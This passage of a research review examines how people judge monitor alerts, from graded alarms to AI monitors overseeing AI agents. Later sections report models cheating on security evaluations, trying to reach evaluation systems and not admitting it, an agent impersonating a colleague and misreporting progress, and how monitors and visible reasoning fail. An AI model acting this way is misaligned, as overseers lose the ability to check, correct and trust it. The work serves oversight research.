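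The gauge, video-feed and smart-home experiments didn't test this directly, because each aid had its own gauge, feed or room, so participants never saw two aids agree or disagree about the same event. If two monitors covered the same event, people could find it easier to tell which is more reliable, since each disagreement means one of them is wrong, and a check of the raw data may show which. Frequent disagreement could also discredit both, as it may have discredited the AI in Lu and colleagues' film-review experiment.

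When two monitors watch the same event, blended trust is hard to distinguish from sound reasoning. An operator who doubts the good monitor's alert because the poor one is silent may be correctly treating that silence as weak evidence against the alert. Researchers could separate the two by having the good monitor cover some cases alone and testing whether people become less willing to follow its alerts in those cases after the poor monitor makes mistakes elsewhere.

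## Which alert designs help people tell true alerts from false ones?

Alerts graded by how likely they are to be true, and displays that offer evidence to check instead of a verdict, have helped people tell right signals from wrong ones. Most other designs mainly change how often people follow a system. The studies of graded alerts used simulated alarms and the studies of evidence displays used AI advice, so neither tested AI monitors directly.

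### Splitting one alert into several levels

Many monitors calculate a score for each case, such as how closely part of an image resembles smoke. A yes-or-no alarm compares that score with one threshold. A likelihood alarm adds a higher threshold, so a score between the two triggers a "warning" and a score above both triggers an "alarm". It flags the same cases as the yes-or-no alarm, but people can see which alerts are more likely to be true.

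In 2014, Wiczorek and Manzey compared a yes-or-no alarm with a graded alarm, using 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. Both designs flagged 68 of every 100 containers, and 29 of those were faulty, a PPV of 43%. The graded alarm divided the 68 into 16 alarms, of which 14 were true (88%), and 52 warnings, of which 15 were true (29%).

When people couldn't check the containers, they acted on about 70% of the alarms from the yes-or-no system. With the graded system, they acted on 99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings. They presumably treated true and false alerts within each level alike, since they had no other information. If so, they would have acted on about 20 of the 29 true alerts and 27 of the 39 false ones with the yes-or-no system, and about 19 true and 13 false ones with the graded system. The grades would then have roughly halved the unnecessary repairs without helping people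 catch more faults.

Other participants could look at a picture that always showed whether a container was faulty. Those with the yes-or-no alarm checked 92% of their alerts. Those with the graded alarm checked 92% of the warnings but only 37% of the alarms, and followed the rest without checking. Both groups made equally few mistakes about containers, but people with the graded alarm completed more of their other work, so grades mostly save time when a perfect check is available.

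That saving may not be dependable. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey found no advantage for graded alarms in two later experiments once checking took more effort (*Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*). Wiczorek and Manzey also describe an experiment by Bustamante in which people with graded alarms gained nothing from a check that always left at least 12% uncertainty. The participants may have thought they already knew enough from the grade.

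### Three levels, four levels or a stricter alarm

More alert levels give people more information but also more to remember. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk gave 44 students an alarm with two, three or four levels, counting the green "all clear" as one. The students could not check the containers. The four-level alarm split the 52 warnings into 18 amber, half of them true, and 34 yellow, 18% of them true.

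On average, students acted on 38 of the 68 yes-or-no alerts. With three levels, they acted on all 16 alarms and 12 of the 52 warnings. With four, they acted on all 16 alarms, 12 of the 18 amber warnings and 1 of the 34 yellow ones. The table gives estimates of how many of those alerts were true. These estimates again assume that people couldn't tell true alerts from false ones within a level.

| Alarm | True alerts acted on, out of 29 | False alerts acted on, out of 39 | Wrong decisions about alerts | Sensitivity (d′) |
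|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 16 | 22 | 35 | 0 |
| Three levels | 17 | 11 | 22 | 0.87 |
| Four levels | 20 | 9 | 18 | 1.26 |

All three groups acted on a similar number of alerts, so the grades changed which alerts people followed more than how many. With four levels, students came close to the best possible result of 17 wrong decisions. The differences in wrong decisions were statistically clear. The reduction came from fewer unnecessary repairs, and the small drop in missed faults could have been due to chance.

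The students with four levels may have ignored most of the detail. They treated yellow warnings almost like green lights and followed most amber ones, so they might have done as well with a yes-or-no alarm set at the threshold between yellow and amber. In *Do we really need more stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested this with 60 students and found that the stricter yes-or-no alarm did better than every other design, including the one with four levels.

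The strict alarm had a PPV of 69%, and everyone who used it acted on every alert. By design, it missed about seven of the 30 faulty containers, compared with one for the other alarms. But people using the more sensitive alarms ignored so many true alerts that they missed more faults in total than people using the strict one. The four-level alarm still improved discrimination compared with the sensitive yes-or-no alarm, while the improvement with the three-level alarm could have been chance. Zirk and colleagues mention another experiment from their laboratory in which four levels worked clearly better than three.

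A strict alarm would be a risky choice where a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. Suppose a miss does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary repair. Following every alert from the sensitive alarm would mean one miss and 39 unnecessary repairs, for a total harm of 49. Following every alert from the strict alarm would mean about seven misses and 11 unnecessary repairs, for a total of 81. However, if people followed the sensitive alarm as rarely as the 44 students did, the total would be about 160. Which alarm is better therefore depends on whether people would follow more alerts once misses mattered more. These experiments can't show that because they penalised both mistakes equally.

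The strict alarm also hides weak signals that someone could have checked. Graded alerts make the most sense when people can respond differently to each level, for example by checking another camera after a warning and sending a crew after an alarm.

### When a warning affects the next diagnosis

Ignoring low-level warnings can have a less obvious drawback when one fault changes how another looks. In *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator*, Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues (2012) had 60 students control a simulated water system while monitoring for two faults, a steam line break and a ruptured tube. A steam line break could make the indicators for the ruptured tube misleading.

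Half of the ordinary alarms were true. The graded version was much more informative, since 90% of its "alarms" but only 10% of its "warnings" were true. Students first decided whether to acknowledge an alert. If they did, they saw the indicators and made a diagnosis. The scores below run from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is chance.

| Decision | Ordinary alarm | Graded alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Which steam line alerts to acknowledge | 0.47 | 0.92 |
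| Whether the steam line had broken | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Whether the tube had ruptured | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The diagnosis scores are better evidence that grades help than the large gap in the top row is. The top-row score for ordinary alarms was almost certain to be near chance, because students had no way to tell a true ordinary alarm from a false one until they opened the indicators. For the diagnosis, both groups could look at the indicators before they answered.

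Graded alarms didn't help in every combination. Students who had graded alarms for the steam line and ordinary ones for the tube tended to skip the steam line indicators. They then had trouble deciding which tube alerts to acknowledge, because they hadn't confirmed whether the steam line had broken. Ragsdale and colleagues point out that the ordinary alarm sometimes led to better diagnoses because it made people look at the indicators. A wildfire operator who learns to skip weak warnings could similarly miss the fog or dust that would explain a stronger alert an hour later.

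### Showing agreement, conflict and independence

Alerts could also be graded by agreement between monitors, with a high level when two independent monitors flag a case and a low level when only one does. None of the graded-alarm experiments defined their levels this way. Studies of AI advice have instead tested whether people benefit from seeing the separate verdicts.

In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, showing people the AI's separate conclusions from each type of data beside its combined conclusion made them follow its advice more often but didn't help them spot wrong advice. The paper also reports that professionals who use diagnostic AI want to see these separate conclusions so that they can apply their own expertise to them.

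The paper also proposes three untested displays. One would show the separate verdicts only when they conflict. Another would state what a conflict means for the system's reliability, and the third would explain the conflict instead of giving the argument for each verdict.

Showing only conflicts between signals would avoid encouraging people to follow uninformative agreement. But in the used-car experiment, seeing a conflict barely changed what people did, so a conflict-only display would probably have worked much like the combined verdict alone. Such a display would also be a mistake when monitors are independent, because it would hide their agreement, which is strong evidence. Regular users might also learn that the signals agree whenever no conflict is shown.

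Another untested idea is to tell people whether the signals are independent, for example with a note that both detectors use the same camera. A note may not be enough, since many of Enke and Zimmermann's participants double-counted information despite knowing how it overlapped. A designer could instead report how often joint alerts have been true, such as 26 of the last 100, so people don't have to combine the signals themselves. That figure accounts for shared errors, although with 100 alerts it would be uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. Someone would also have to check whether each alert was true.

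### What happens when a second AI argues against the first

Showing people an opposing prediction and an explanation for it can reduce how often they follow wrong advice. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) analysed results from 178 people who judged whether 20 hotel reviews were real or fake. An AI predicted the answer for each review and was wrong on eight. One group saw only the AI's prediction, and a second also saw the words that supported it. A third group saw both of these, plus another model's opposite prediction and its supporting words.

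People who saw the dissenting explanation followed the main model's wrong predictions less often than people who saw only the supporting one, but their overall accuracy did not change significantly. A fourth group saw words that a single model had picked out as evidence for and against the prediction. This group followed wrong predictions more often than the group with the dissenting model, so seeing more information or both sides of the case does not fully explain the effect.

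Reingold and colleagues argue that accuracy would have fallen if people had simply become more distrustful. But the main model was right on only 60% of the reviews. If people had followed its right and wrong predictions each 15 percentage points less often, their accuracy would have fallen by just three points. With about 45 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a change that small.

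The two models disagreed about every review in the experiment, so only the content of the explanations could help people tell which predictions were wrong. No group saw the second model's prediction without its explanation, so the effect of the explanation itself is unclear. A monitor that showed dissent only on doubtful alerts would give people another clue about which alerts were false, but the experiment didn't test this design.

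### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

The most thorough comparison of displays comes from research on amplified oversight, which aims to use AI to help people supervise AI systems, including ones more capable than people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web for evidence, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict.

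The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence. They took the majority answer as the verdict and the share of runs that gave that answer as the confidence. This confidence predicted fairly well how likely the verdict was to be right.

The AI's confidence worked well for deciding which sentences needed human judgment. Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of the workers. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the workers were right 71.3% of the time. Using the workers' answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

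Jain and colleagues then tested nine displays on the low-confidence sentences, each with a different group of people. A tenth group had no help. Each group had about 72 people. The table shows how often people answered correctly when the AI's verdict was right and when it was wrong. "Better" and "worse" mark statistically significant differences from the group with no help.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
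|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict alone | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Verdict, reasoning and evidence | 86% (better) | Worse |
| Verdict, reasoning, evidence and confidence | 84% (better) | Worse |
| Two full cases for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

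Search results with quotations were the only help that improved overall accuracy. People who saw the verdict with its reasoning did best when the AI was right, but they lost that advantage when it was wrong. Showing people a case for each side avoided this harm but also removed the benefit, possibly because they ignored both cases.

The quotations improved accuracy and also helped people tell the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones. Sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.85 with no help to 1.18 with quotations, if agreeing with the AI counts as following it even for people who never saw its verdict. With quotations, people agreed with more right verdicts and slightly fewer wrong ones.

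In a further experiment, the researchers showed people the quotations and collected enough answers to take majority votes. Using these votes for the low-confidence sentences raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. This comparison is weaker than the one between displays because the earlier votes came from a separate experiment. Earlier participants could also take part again, so practice may explain part of the gain.

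By the last round, practice had raised people's individual accuracy without help from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences. Quotations no longer made a detectable difference on the low-confidence sentences, and the full display with verdict and confidence now made people less accurate overall. A display that helps new staff could become useless or harmful as they gain experience, so designers would need to keep testing it.

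Evidence also takes time to read. People in the further experiment completed about 15 sentences an hour. At that speed, one person would need about 39 hours to review the 585 alerts from the earlier example. An image of a possible smoke plume is much quicker to judge than a factual claim, but a busy control room might still use evidence displays only for uncertain alerts to save time.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in people who used a language model to answer questions. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when they could see sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

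Explanations can still help if they make an answer easier to verify. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes experiments in which people over-relied less on an AI when its explanation was simpler than the task or when a correct answer paid more. But the same display may not suit everyone. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of individual predictions reduced over-reliance among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, but increased it among people who do.

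### Asking for a judgement first

Designers can also make people reach their own conclusion before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means adding a step that makes people think before they accept advice. It usually reduces overall reliance on the AI, which helps only where people follow too much wrong advice.

The explanation people see after making a first judgement can also affect how much they over-rely on an AI. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites earlier experiments in which people over-relied less when they decided first and then saw why the AI recommended its answer. In the paper's own experiment, people who decided first then saw reasons to prefer the AI's choice to their own, and deciding first no longer reduced over-reliance. The researchers suspect that the direct comparison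 was more persuasive.

A more selective approach is to ask for the person's own judgment first only when they are more likely than the AI to be right. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) estimated a person's chance of being right on each case from how that person would probably have judged similar cases. They tested three ways of using these estimates in an income prediction task. One showed people both their own and the AI's chance of being right, and the other two used the estimates to adapt either the procedure or the recommendation. In an experiment with 293 people, all three led to more appropriate trust than showing the AI's confidence alone, especially when the AI was wrong. They also improved team performance.

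Both approaches are harder to use with a monitor. The method used by Ma and colleagues requires past cases with known answers, and a control room may have few confirmed examples of a rare problem. If operators are asked for their own judgement first, they will guess that the monitor has flagged the case, unless the system also asks about cases without alerts. Adding one such case for each of the 585 alerts would double the work, and the first judgements alone would take 6.5 hours at 20 seconds each. They would also delay the response to every real problem.

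### Giving feedback on outcomes

Feedback helped people use an accurate aid in Wiczorek and Meyer's 2019 experiment, and it may partly explain why graded alarms worked. People in the graded-alarm experiments practised with feedback before the main task, and in the comparisons of three and four levels they also learned how often alerts at each level were true. Operators who had to guess what a level such as "amber" meant might not use it as well.

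Following up a random sample of dismissed alerts would take a control room less work than following up all of them. If 5% of dismissed alerts were true, a sample of 100 would contain about five true alerts, enough to show operators that they were missing real problems but too few to measure precisely the share of dismissed alerts that were true.

### Adding sound, light or vibration

Presenting an alert through several senses helps people notice it but gives them no more reason to believe it. Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* that sound can interrupt someone who is looking elsewhere, and a flashing light then shows where the problem is. Vibration can alert people when their eyes and ears are busy. Cun, Fan and colleagues warn in *Optimizing Multimodal Alarm Design for Attention Allocation in Discrete Monitoring Tasks* that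 long periods of monitoring and demanding emergencies can overload sight and hearing.

Suppose that adding a sound raises the share of alerts an operator notices from 80% to 98%. In the earlier example, the operator would notice 88 of the 90 true alerts instead of 72, but also 485 of the 495 false ones instead of 396. The PPV of the noticed alerts would still be about 15%. Noticing 16 more real problems could well justify 89 more interruptions, as long as the interruptions don't lead the operator to ignore the sound. Designers can limit interruptions by reserving the most intrusive signals for the highest level of a graded alarm.

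### Silencing alerts about things the operator has seen

A true alert can still be a nuisance if the operator already knows about the problem. Engineers can reduce such alerts by grouping alarms that usually occur together, or by adjusting thresholds to suit the equipment's current mode or a particular patient. Herdt and colleagues cite a method that cut alarms on helicopter flights by 80%. Grouping could also stop operators from counting one fault as several pieces of evidence. Letting operators change the thresholds is riskier because it sometimes leads to more missed events and gives them more settings to manage.

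Herdt and colleagues tried using eye movements to infer which alarms a person already expected. They asked 24 engineering students to watch plant readings for alarms while keeping a water tank at the right level. The system muted an alarm if the student had looked at the reading at least twice shortly before the alarm and the reading met a further condition, such as being close to its limit. A muted alarm made no sound and had a yellow outline instead of a bright highlight.

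Students preferred the muted alarms but didn't control the tank significantly better with them. They had to click on a reading when they expected it to trigger an alarm. The odds that they had correctly predicted an alarm were almost four times as high for alarms the system muted as for those it didn't. Still, they often failed to predict the muted alarms. They may have looked at a reading repeatedly because it confused them, or because it was fluctuating and caught their eye.

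This design can't help people tell true alerts from false ones, because it adjusts the alert according to what they have looked at, not whether there is a problem. The danger is that it weakens a true alert for someone who has looked at the problem without recognising it. For example, an operator who had glanced twice at a plume and taken it for dust would get a weaker alert, when a stronger one might have made them look again.

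## What is known from real workplaces and from people who oversee AI agents?

In some workplace cases, people had both an AI alert and a second signal, but researchers have rarely measured how the second signal affected their decisions. Research on AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, has measured how often AI monitors err and how often people miss faults in an agent's work. No known study has shown people alerts about an agent's behaviour and varied whether a second signal supported those alerts. The closest experiments tested AI monitors that were given an answer along with the reasoning they were checking, and programmers who saw passing tests alongside an agent's code.

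### Three cases from practice

On 20 October 2025, an AI gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, misidentified a student's bag of crisps as a gun. The school district's security staff reviewed the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it. The principal, who apparently didn't know about the cancellation, reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Police handcuffed and searched the 16-year-old.

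The second signal here came from a person who reviewed the evidence and got the right answer, but it failed because it didn't reach the people who acted. The alert may even have seemed better supported by the time it reached police, because they heard about it from a colleague at the school and not from a machine, although the colleague's report added no evidence to the original alert.

A different problem in hospitals is that doctors often already suspect what an alert warns about. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues evaluated a widely used sepsis warning model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model flagged 6,971 stays, and 843 of those patients had sepsis, a PPV of 12%. It missed another 1,709 patients with sepsis, about two-thirds of the total.

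Of the 843 patients the model correctly flagged, 183 had not received timely antibiotics. Doctors had probably already suspected an infection in most of the other 660, so the alert only confirmed their suspicion. That confirmation was weak, because the model flagged 33% of stays with sepsis and 17% of stays without it, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. A doctor who already thought sepsis was 50% likely should have raised that estimate to about 66% after an alert, and by less if the model was partly responding to signs of the doctor's own suspicion, such as the tests they had ordered. The evaluation compared records, so it can't show how much doctors actually changed their estimates.

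The third case comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes a model given a test that a set-up error had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service and tried to reach the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, and staff then strengthened the systems.

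Investigators of such an incident can ask the model what it did or read its written reasoning, but the institute found neither to be a reliable way to check an alert. It ran five leading models through 475 tests each, and all five cheated at least sometimes. When asked, the models both identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Some had written almost no reasoning about the step in question. A denial, or written reasoning that showed no sign of cheating, was therefore a weak reason to dismiss an alert. The institute now uses both an AI monitor and manual review.

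### What a monitor of an agent can read

AI companies, outside evaluators and governments already use AI models to monitor other AI systems, according to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). Such a monitor can receive an agent's actions, its outputs, the activity inside its neural network, and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes down as it works (OpenAI, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*). *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) proposed reading this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave.

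Clean reasoning, sensible actions and a good final result all come from the same agent, so one misunderstanding can shape all three. A reviewer might still count them as three separate reasons to dismiss a flag.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Its messages were consistent with one another and with its plan, so anyone who only compared them would have missed the mistake, which was visible in the chat's list of users.

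Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, which agents could have used for a cross-check, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

These figures need some caution because an AI model, Claude, labelled the runs with hindsight. The sample also includes only failures, so it doesn't show how often similar "contrary evidence" appears in runs that go well. A reviewer who stopped an agent whenever something looked inconsistent might mostly interrupt successful runs.

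Even the final answer may be misleading. In 26 of 58 failed runs in one collection, a content filter shut down the lead agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. This finding came from a text search of the raw records, so it doesn't depend on Claude's labels.

A correct result is also limited evidence of sound reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that when models answer school maths problems correctly, their written reasoning is often invalid, particularly on harder problems.

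### Why visible reasoning is becoming a weaker signal

OpenAI has described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor, but has warned that this may not last. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues' *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, describes how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and have more control over what their written reasoning shows. The institute also thinks that no other method can yet fully replace monitoring this reasoning.

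This change mostly affects how much clean reasoning should reassure someone reviewing a flag. Suppose a flag has a 15% chance of being true before the reviewer reads the agent's reasoning, and suspicious passages appear in the reasoning in 5% of false cases. The table shows how likely the reviewer should then think the flag is to be true if suspicious passages appear in 80% of true cases, and if that share falls to 40%.

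| Suspicious reasoning appears in | Probability if the reasoning looks suspicious | Probability if it looks clean |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of true cases | 74% | 4% |
| 40% of true cases | 59% | 10% |

Suspicious reasoning would still be a good reason to investigate. But a reviewer who had learned to dismiss flags whenever the reasoning didn't look suspicious would dismiss more than twice as many true flags.

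### How often language-model monitors are wrong

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors. The benchmark has 1,505 pairs of responses to the same request, one with misbehaviour and one without. The misbehaviour includes writing insecure code, agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion, and exploiting loopholes in a task. Each model either gave only a verdict or also had to quote evidence when it flagged a response. The table gives the overall results for four of the models.

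| Monitor | Missed, verdict only | False alarms, verdict only | Missed, with quotes | False alarms, with quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

Half of the responses in the benchmark involve misbehaviour, so most of these monitors' flags were true. If only 1% of responses involved misbehaviour, about 2% of their verdict-only flags would be true.

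Asking for quotes made all four monitors miss less misbehaviour, but three also raised many more false alarms. Those three became slightly worse at telling misbehaviour from acceptable work (sensitivity, or d′), so the request mainly made them more likely to flag work. Only Qwen3-14B's sensitivity improved. Yang and colleagues suspect that the request encourages monitors to read too much into passages that are easy to quote.

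A quotation lets the person who receives the flag check the claim quickly. It also looks like corroboration, but the same monitor chose it after deciding to flag the response. In this benchmark, flags with quotations were less reliable than flags without them for three of the four monitors.

Error rates also varied widely with the type of misbehaviour. When it gave only a verdict, DeepSeek-V3 missed 1% of safety and permission violations but 33% of cases in which a model gave in to a misleading cue. It also raised false alarms on 65% of the acceptable responses to tasks with loopholes. Users who saw only a single accuracy figure for a monitor would not know about these differences.

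Yang and colleagues mostly chose cheap models, all now old. They built many of the cases by adding misleading cues to existing questions, so the rates may not apply to misbehaviour that arises without prompting. Newer models do much better on at least one related task. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to find errors in written solutions to very hard physics questions. The best model, Claude Fable 5, flagged 73% of the flawed solutions and 4% of the sound ones. At a base rate of 1%, about 16% of its flags would be true, almost the same as for the monitor in the worked example. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught slightly more flawed solutions (77%) but also flagged 18% of the sound ones, so only about 4% of its flags would be true at that base rate.

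### What happens when a monitor also sees the answer

Yeadon and colleagues mainly tested how a second signal, the correct answer to the question, affects a monitor. A monitor given the answer might check the reasoning better, or it might only check whether the solution reaches that answer.

Three AI models wrote 237 solutions to 79 questions. Physicists and AI models reviewed them, and the lead researcher settled disagreements. Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had errors and a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error. The monitors judged each solution first without help, then with the correct answer and a warning that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

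In another test with seven of the monitors, the researchers left the solutions unchanged but presented a false answer as the correct one. The false answer sometimes matched a solution's wrong conclusion and sometimes contradicted a sound solution.

| What the monitor saw | Solutions | Change in share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True answer, compared with none | Flawed, wrong answer | +30 percentage points |
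| True answer, compared with none | Flawed, right answer | −8 (could be chance) |
| False answer that matched, compared with none | Flawed, wrong answer | −39 |
| False answer that contradicted, compared with the true one | Sound | +58 |

Having the correct answer helped monitors a great deal when a solution's answer was wrong, but gave no detectable help with the 24 solutions in the second row, where the answer was right but the reasoning was flawed. The second row is only weak evidence that having the correct answer makes monitors miss flaws in such solutions. The true effect could be anything from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3, and only two of the 24 solutions had an error that undermined the argument for the answer.

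The false answers had much clearer effects. In 177 cases, a monitor working without an answer found the exact step where a solution first went wrong. When the same monitor was given a false answer that matched the solution's conclusion, it passed 98 of those solutions. With the true answer, it passed only two. When a false answer contradicted a sound solution, 83% of the new flags pointed to a step in the reasoning, although the reference labels showed no error there.

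Some of this influence is reasonable. Overall, 45% of the solutions contained an error, but only 16% of those with the right answer did, so a monitor that relies on the supplied answer should flag fewer solutions that match it. That doesn't justify dropping an error the monitor has already found. Yeadon and colleagues accept that relying on a trustworthy answer can be rational, but they object that supplying the answer in a test makes monitors look better at checking reasoning than they are.

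Better monitors were no safer from false reference answers. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers when it had no reference answer, but only 19% when it was given a false one that matched the solution's answer. False reference answers also occur outside experiments. Of the 99 benchmark questions the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had an official answer that was wrong or made no physical sense.

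These results come from AI monitors judging physics, so they don't directly show how people judge flags. But a person who sees such a monitor's verdict alongside the reference answer could easily count them as two independent signals, even though the answer has already shaped the verdict.

### How developers check agents' work

Software developers probably have the most experience of supervising AI agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most of them used agents daily.

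The developers put a lot of work into instructions and plans before an agent started, but they rarely watched it run. Most never chose to read its reasoning. They concentrated on reviewing the finished code, but there was so much of it that they used shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done, skimmed its summaries, and took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. When they didn't know a programming library or language well, they tended to trust the agent.

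One developer gave the same task to two different agents and felt more confident when their results were similar. This is sensible up to a point, but different models often share errors, and the developer had no obvious way to find out how often the two agents were wrong together.

Some of the developers had agents write both the code and the tests, and an agent that misunderstands a requirement may make the same mistake in both. Several developers recognised that relying on tests instead of reading the code is only as reliable as the tests themselves. One argued that nobody would need to read the code at all if people took full responsibility for reviewing the tests.

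Interviews can show that these habits exist, but not how common they are or how many faults people miss because of them. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most gave agents fairly small tasks. Agents now take on much longer tasks, which makes them harder to watch and their work slower to review.

### Confident while missing the fault

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when faulty code passes automatic checks. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python programming skills each used a coding agent on six tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that the checks caught, and in two it had a "silent" fault that they missed. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run their own examples and question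 the agent before handing in the work.

They fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they missed a fault as when they fixed one (4.12 versus 4.30 in the first half, and 3.94 versus 4.22 in the second).

Passing the checks was only weak evidence that a program had no fault. Four of the six programs had a fault, including two of the four that passed, so a pass lowered the chance of a fault only from 67% to 50%. The participants couldn't have known these figures, and faults are probably rarer in ordinary work, so high confidence after a pass may often be justified there. But they did know that the checks were incomplete, and many handed in faulty work without finding out what the checks had left untested.

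A passing check resembles a monitor's silence more than an alert, so this experiment is about how people rely on silence. It can't show whether people would be equally confident in a false alert that a second signal seemed to support.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had fixed a fault than their confidence was. Sixteen participants fixed one silent fault and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they succeeded. Comparing ratings between people was much less informative, because some people simply gave higher ratings than others. Instead of asking reviewers how sure they were, a supervisor might therefore learn more by asking whether they had checked a case more or less carefully than usual.

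Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They must have spent some of the extra time on repairs, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent checking. When they dealt with the fault, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, which could mean they were reading and thinking. Heart rate and breathing did not differ reliably, and eye movements were not a dependable guide either.

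Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so frequent use of agents doesn't seem to teach people how to check them.

An obvious failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. People fixed a silent fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task right after a visible failure, compared with 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so this is only a hint. Overall, people did no better on silent faults after seeing a visible failure than before.

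### Explanations and trust in AI reviewers

Two other experiments tested how people respond to an AI's explanation when they judge its work. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 people saw an AI's recommendation on whether to accept a code change, with different amounts of explanation. More explanation led to more trust, but people who reported more trust were not more likely to follow the recommendation. A survey of reviewers' trust would therefore have been little help in predicting how they would respond to a flag.

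*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) used a measure closer to calibration:

false trust = wrong answers that people judged correct ÷ all answers that people judged correct

Explanations that only supported the AI's answer produced a very high rate of false trust. The rate was lowest when people saw points both for and against the answer. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, showing people two full cases for opposite verdicts made no clear difference. The two designs differ, and neither study involved flags on agents, but a monitor that shows only the evidence for its flag is closer to the one-sided explanations that led to false trust.

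### How many flags one person can review

Every flag and cross-check takes someone's attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop checking them closely. They also argue that long use of automation weakens the skills needed for supervision. Their proposed remedies include deliberate pauses in the software, rotating reviewers, and training people to notice their own fatigue. This position paper draws on earlier research and doesn't test the remedies.

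Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, put fatigue into a mathematical model. The results come from a simulation, not from observations of tired people. An automated guard scores 125 actions by a coding agent, such as deleting files, and either allows each one or sends it to a human reviewer. The imaginary reviewer makes no mistakes until they reach their capacity. After that:

share of dangerous actions caught = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity), but never below 20%

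With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is down to 20% by the 65th review. The next table shows how many dangerous actions get through if the guard sends everything to the reviewer, and how many at the best setting.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Danger that gets through at that setting | Danger that gets through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
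| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |
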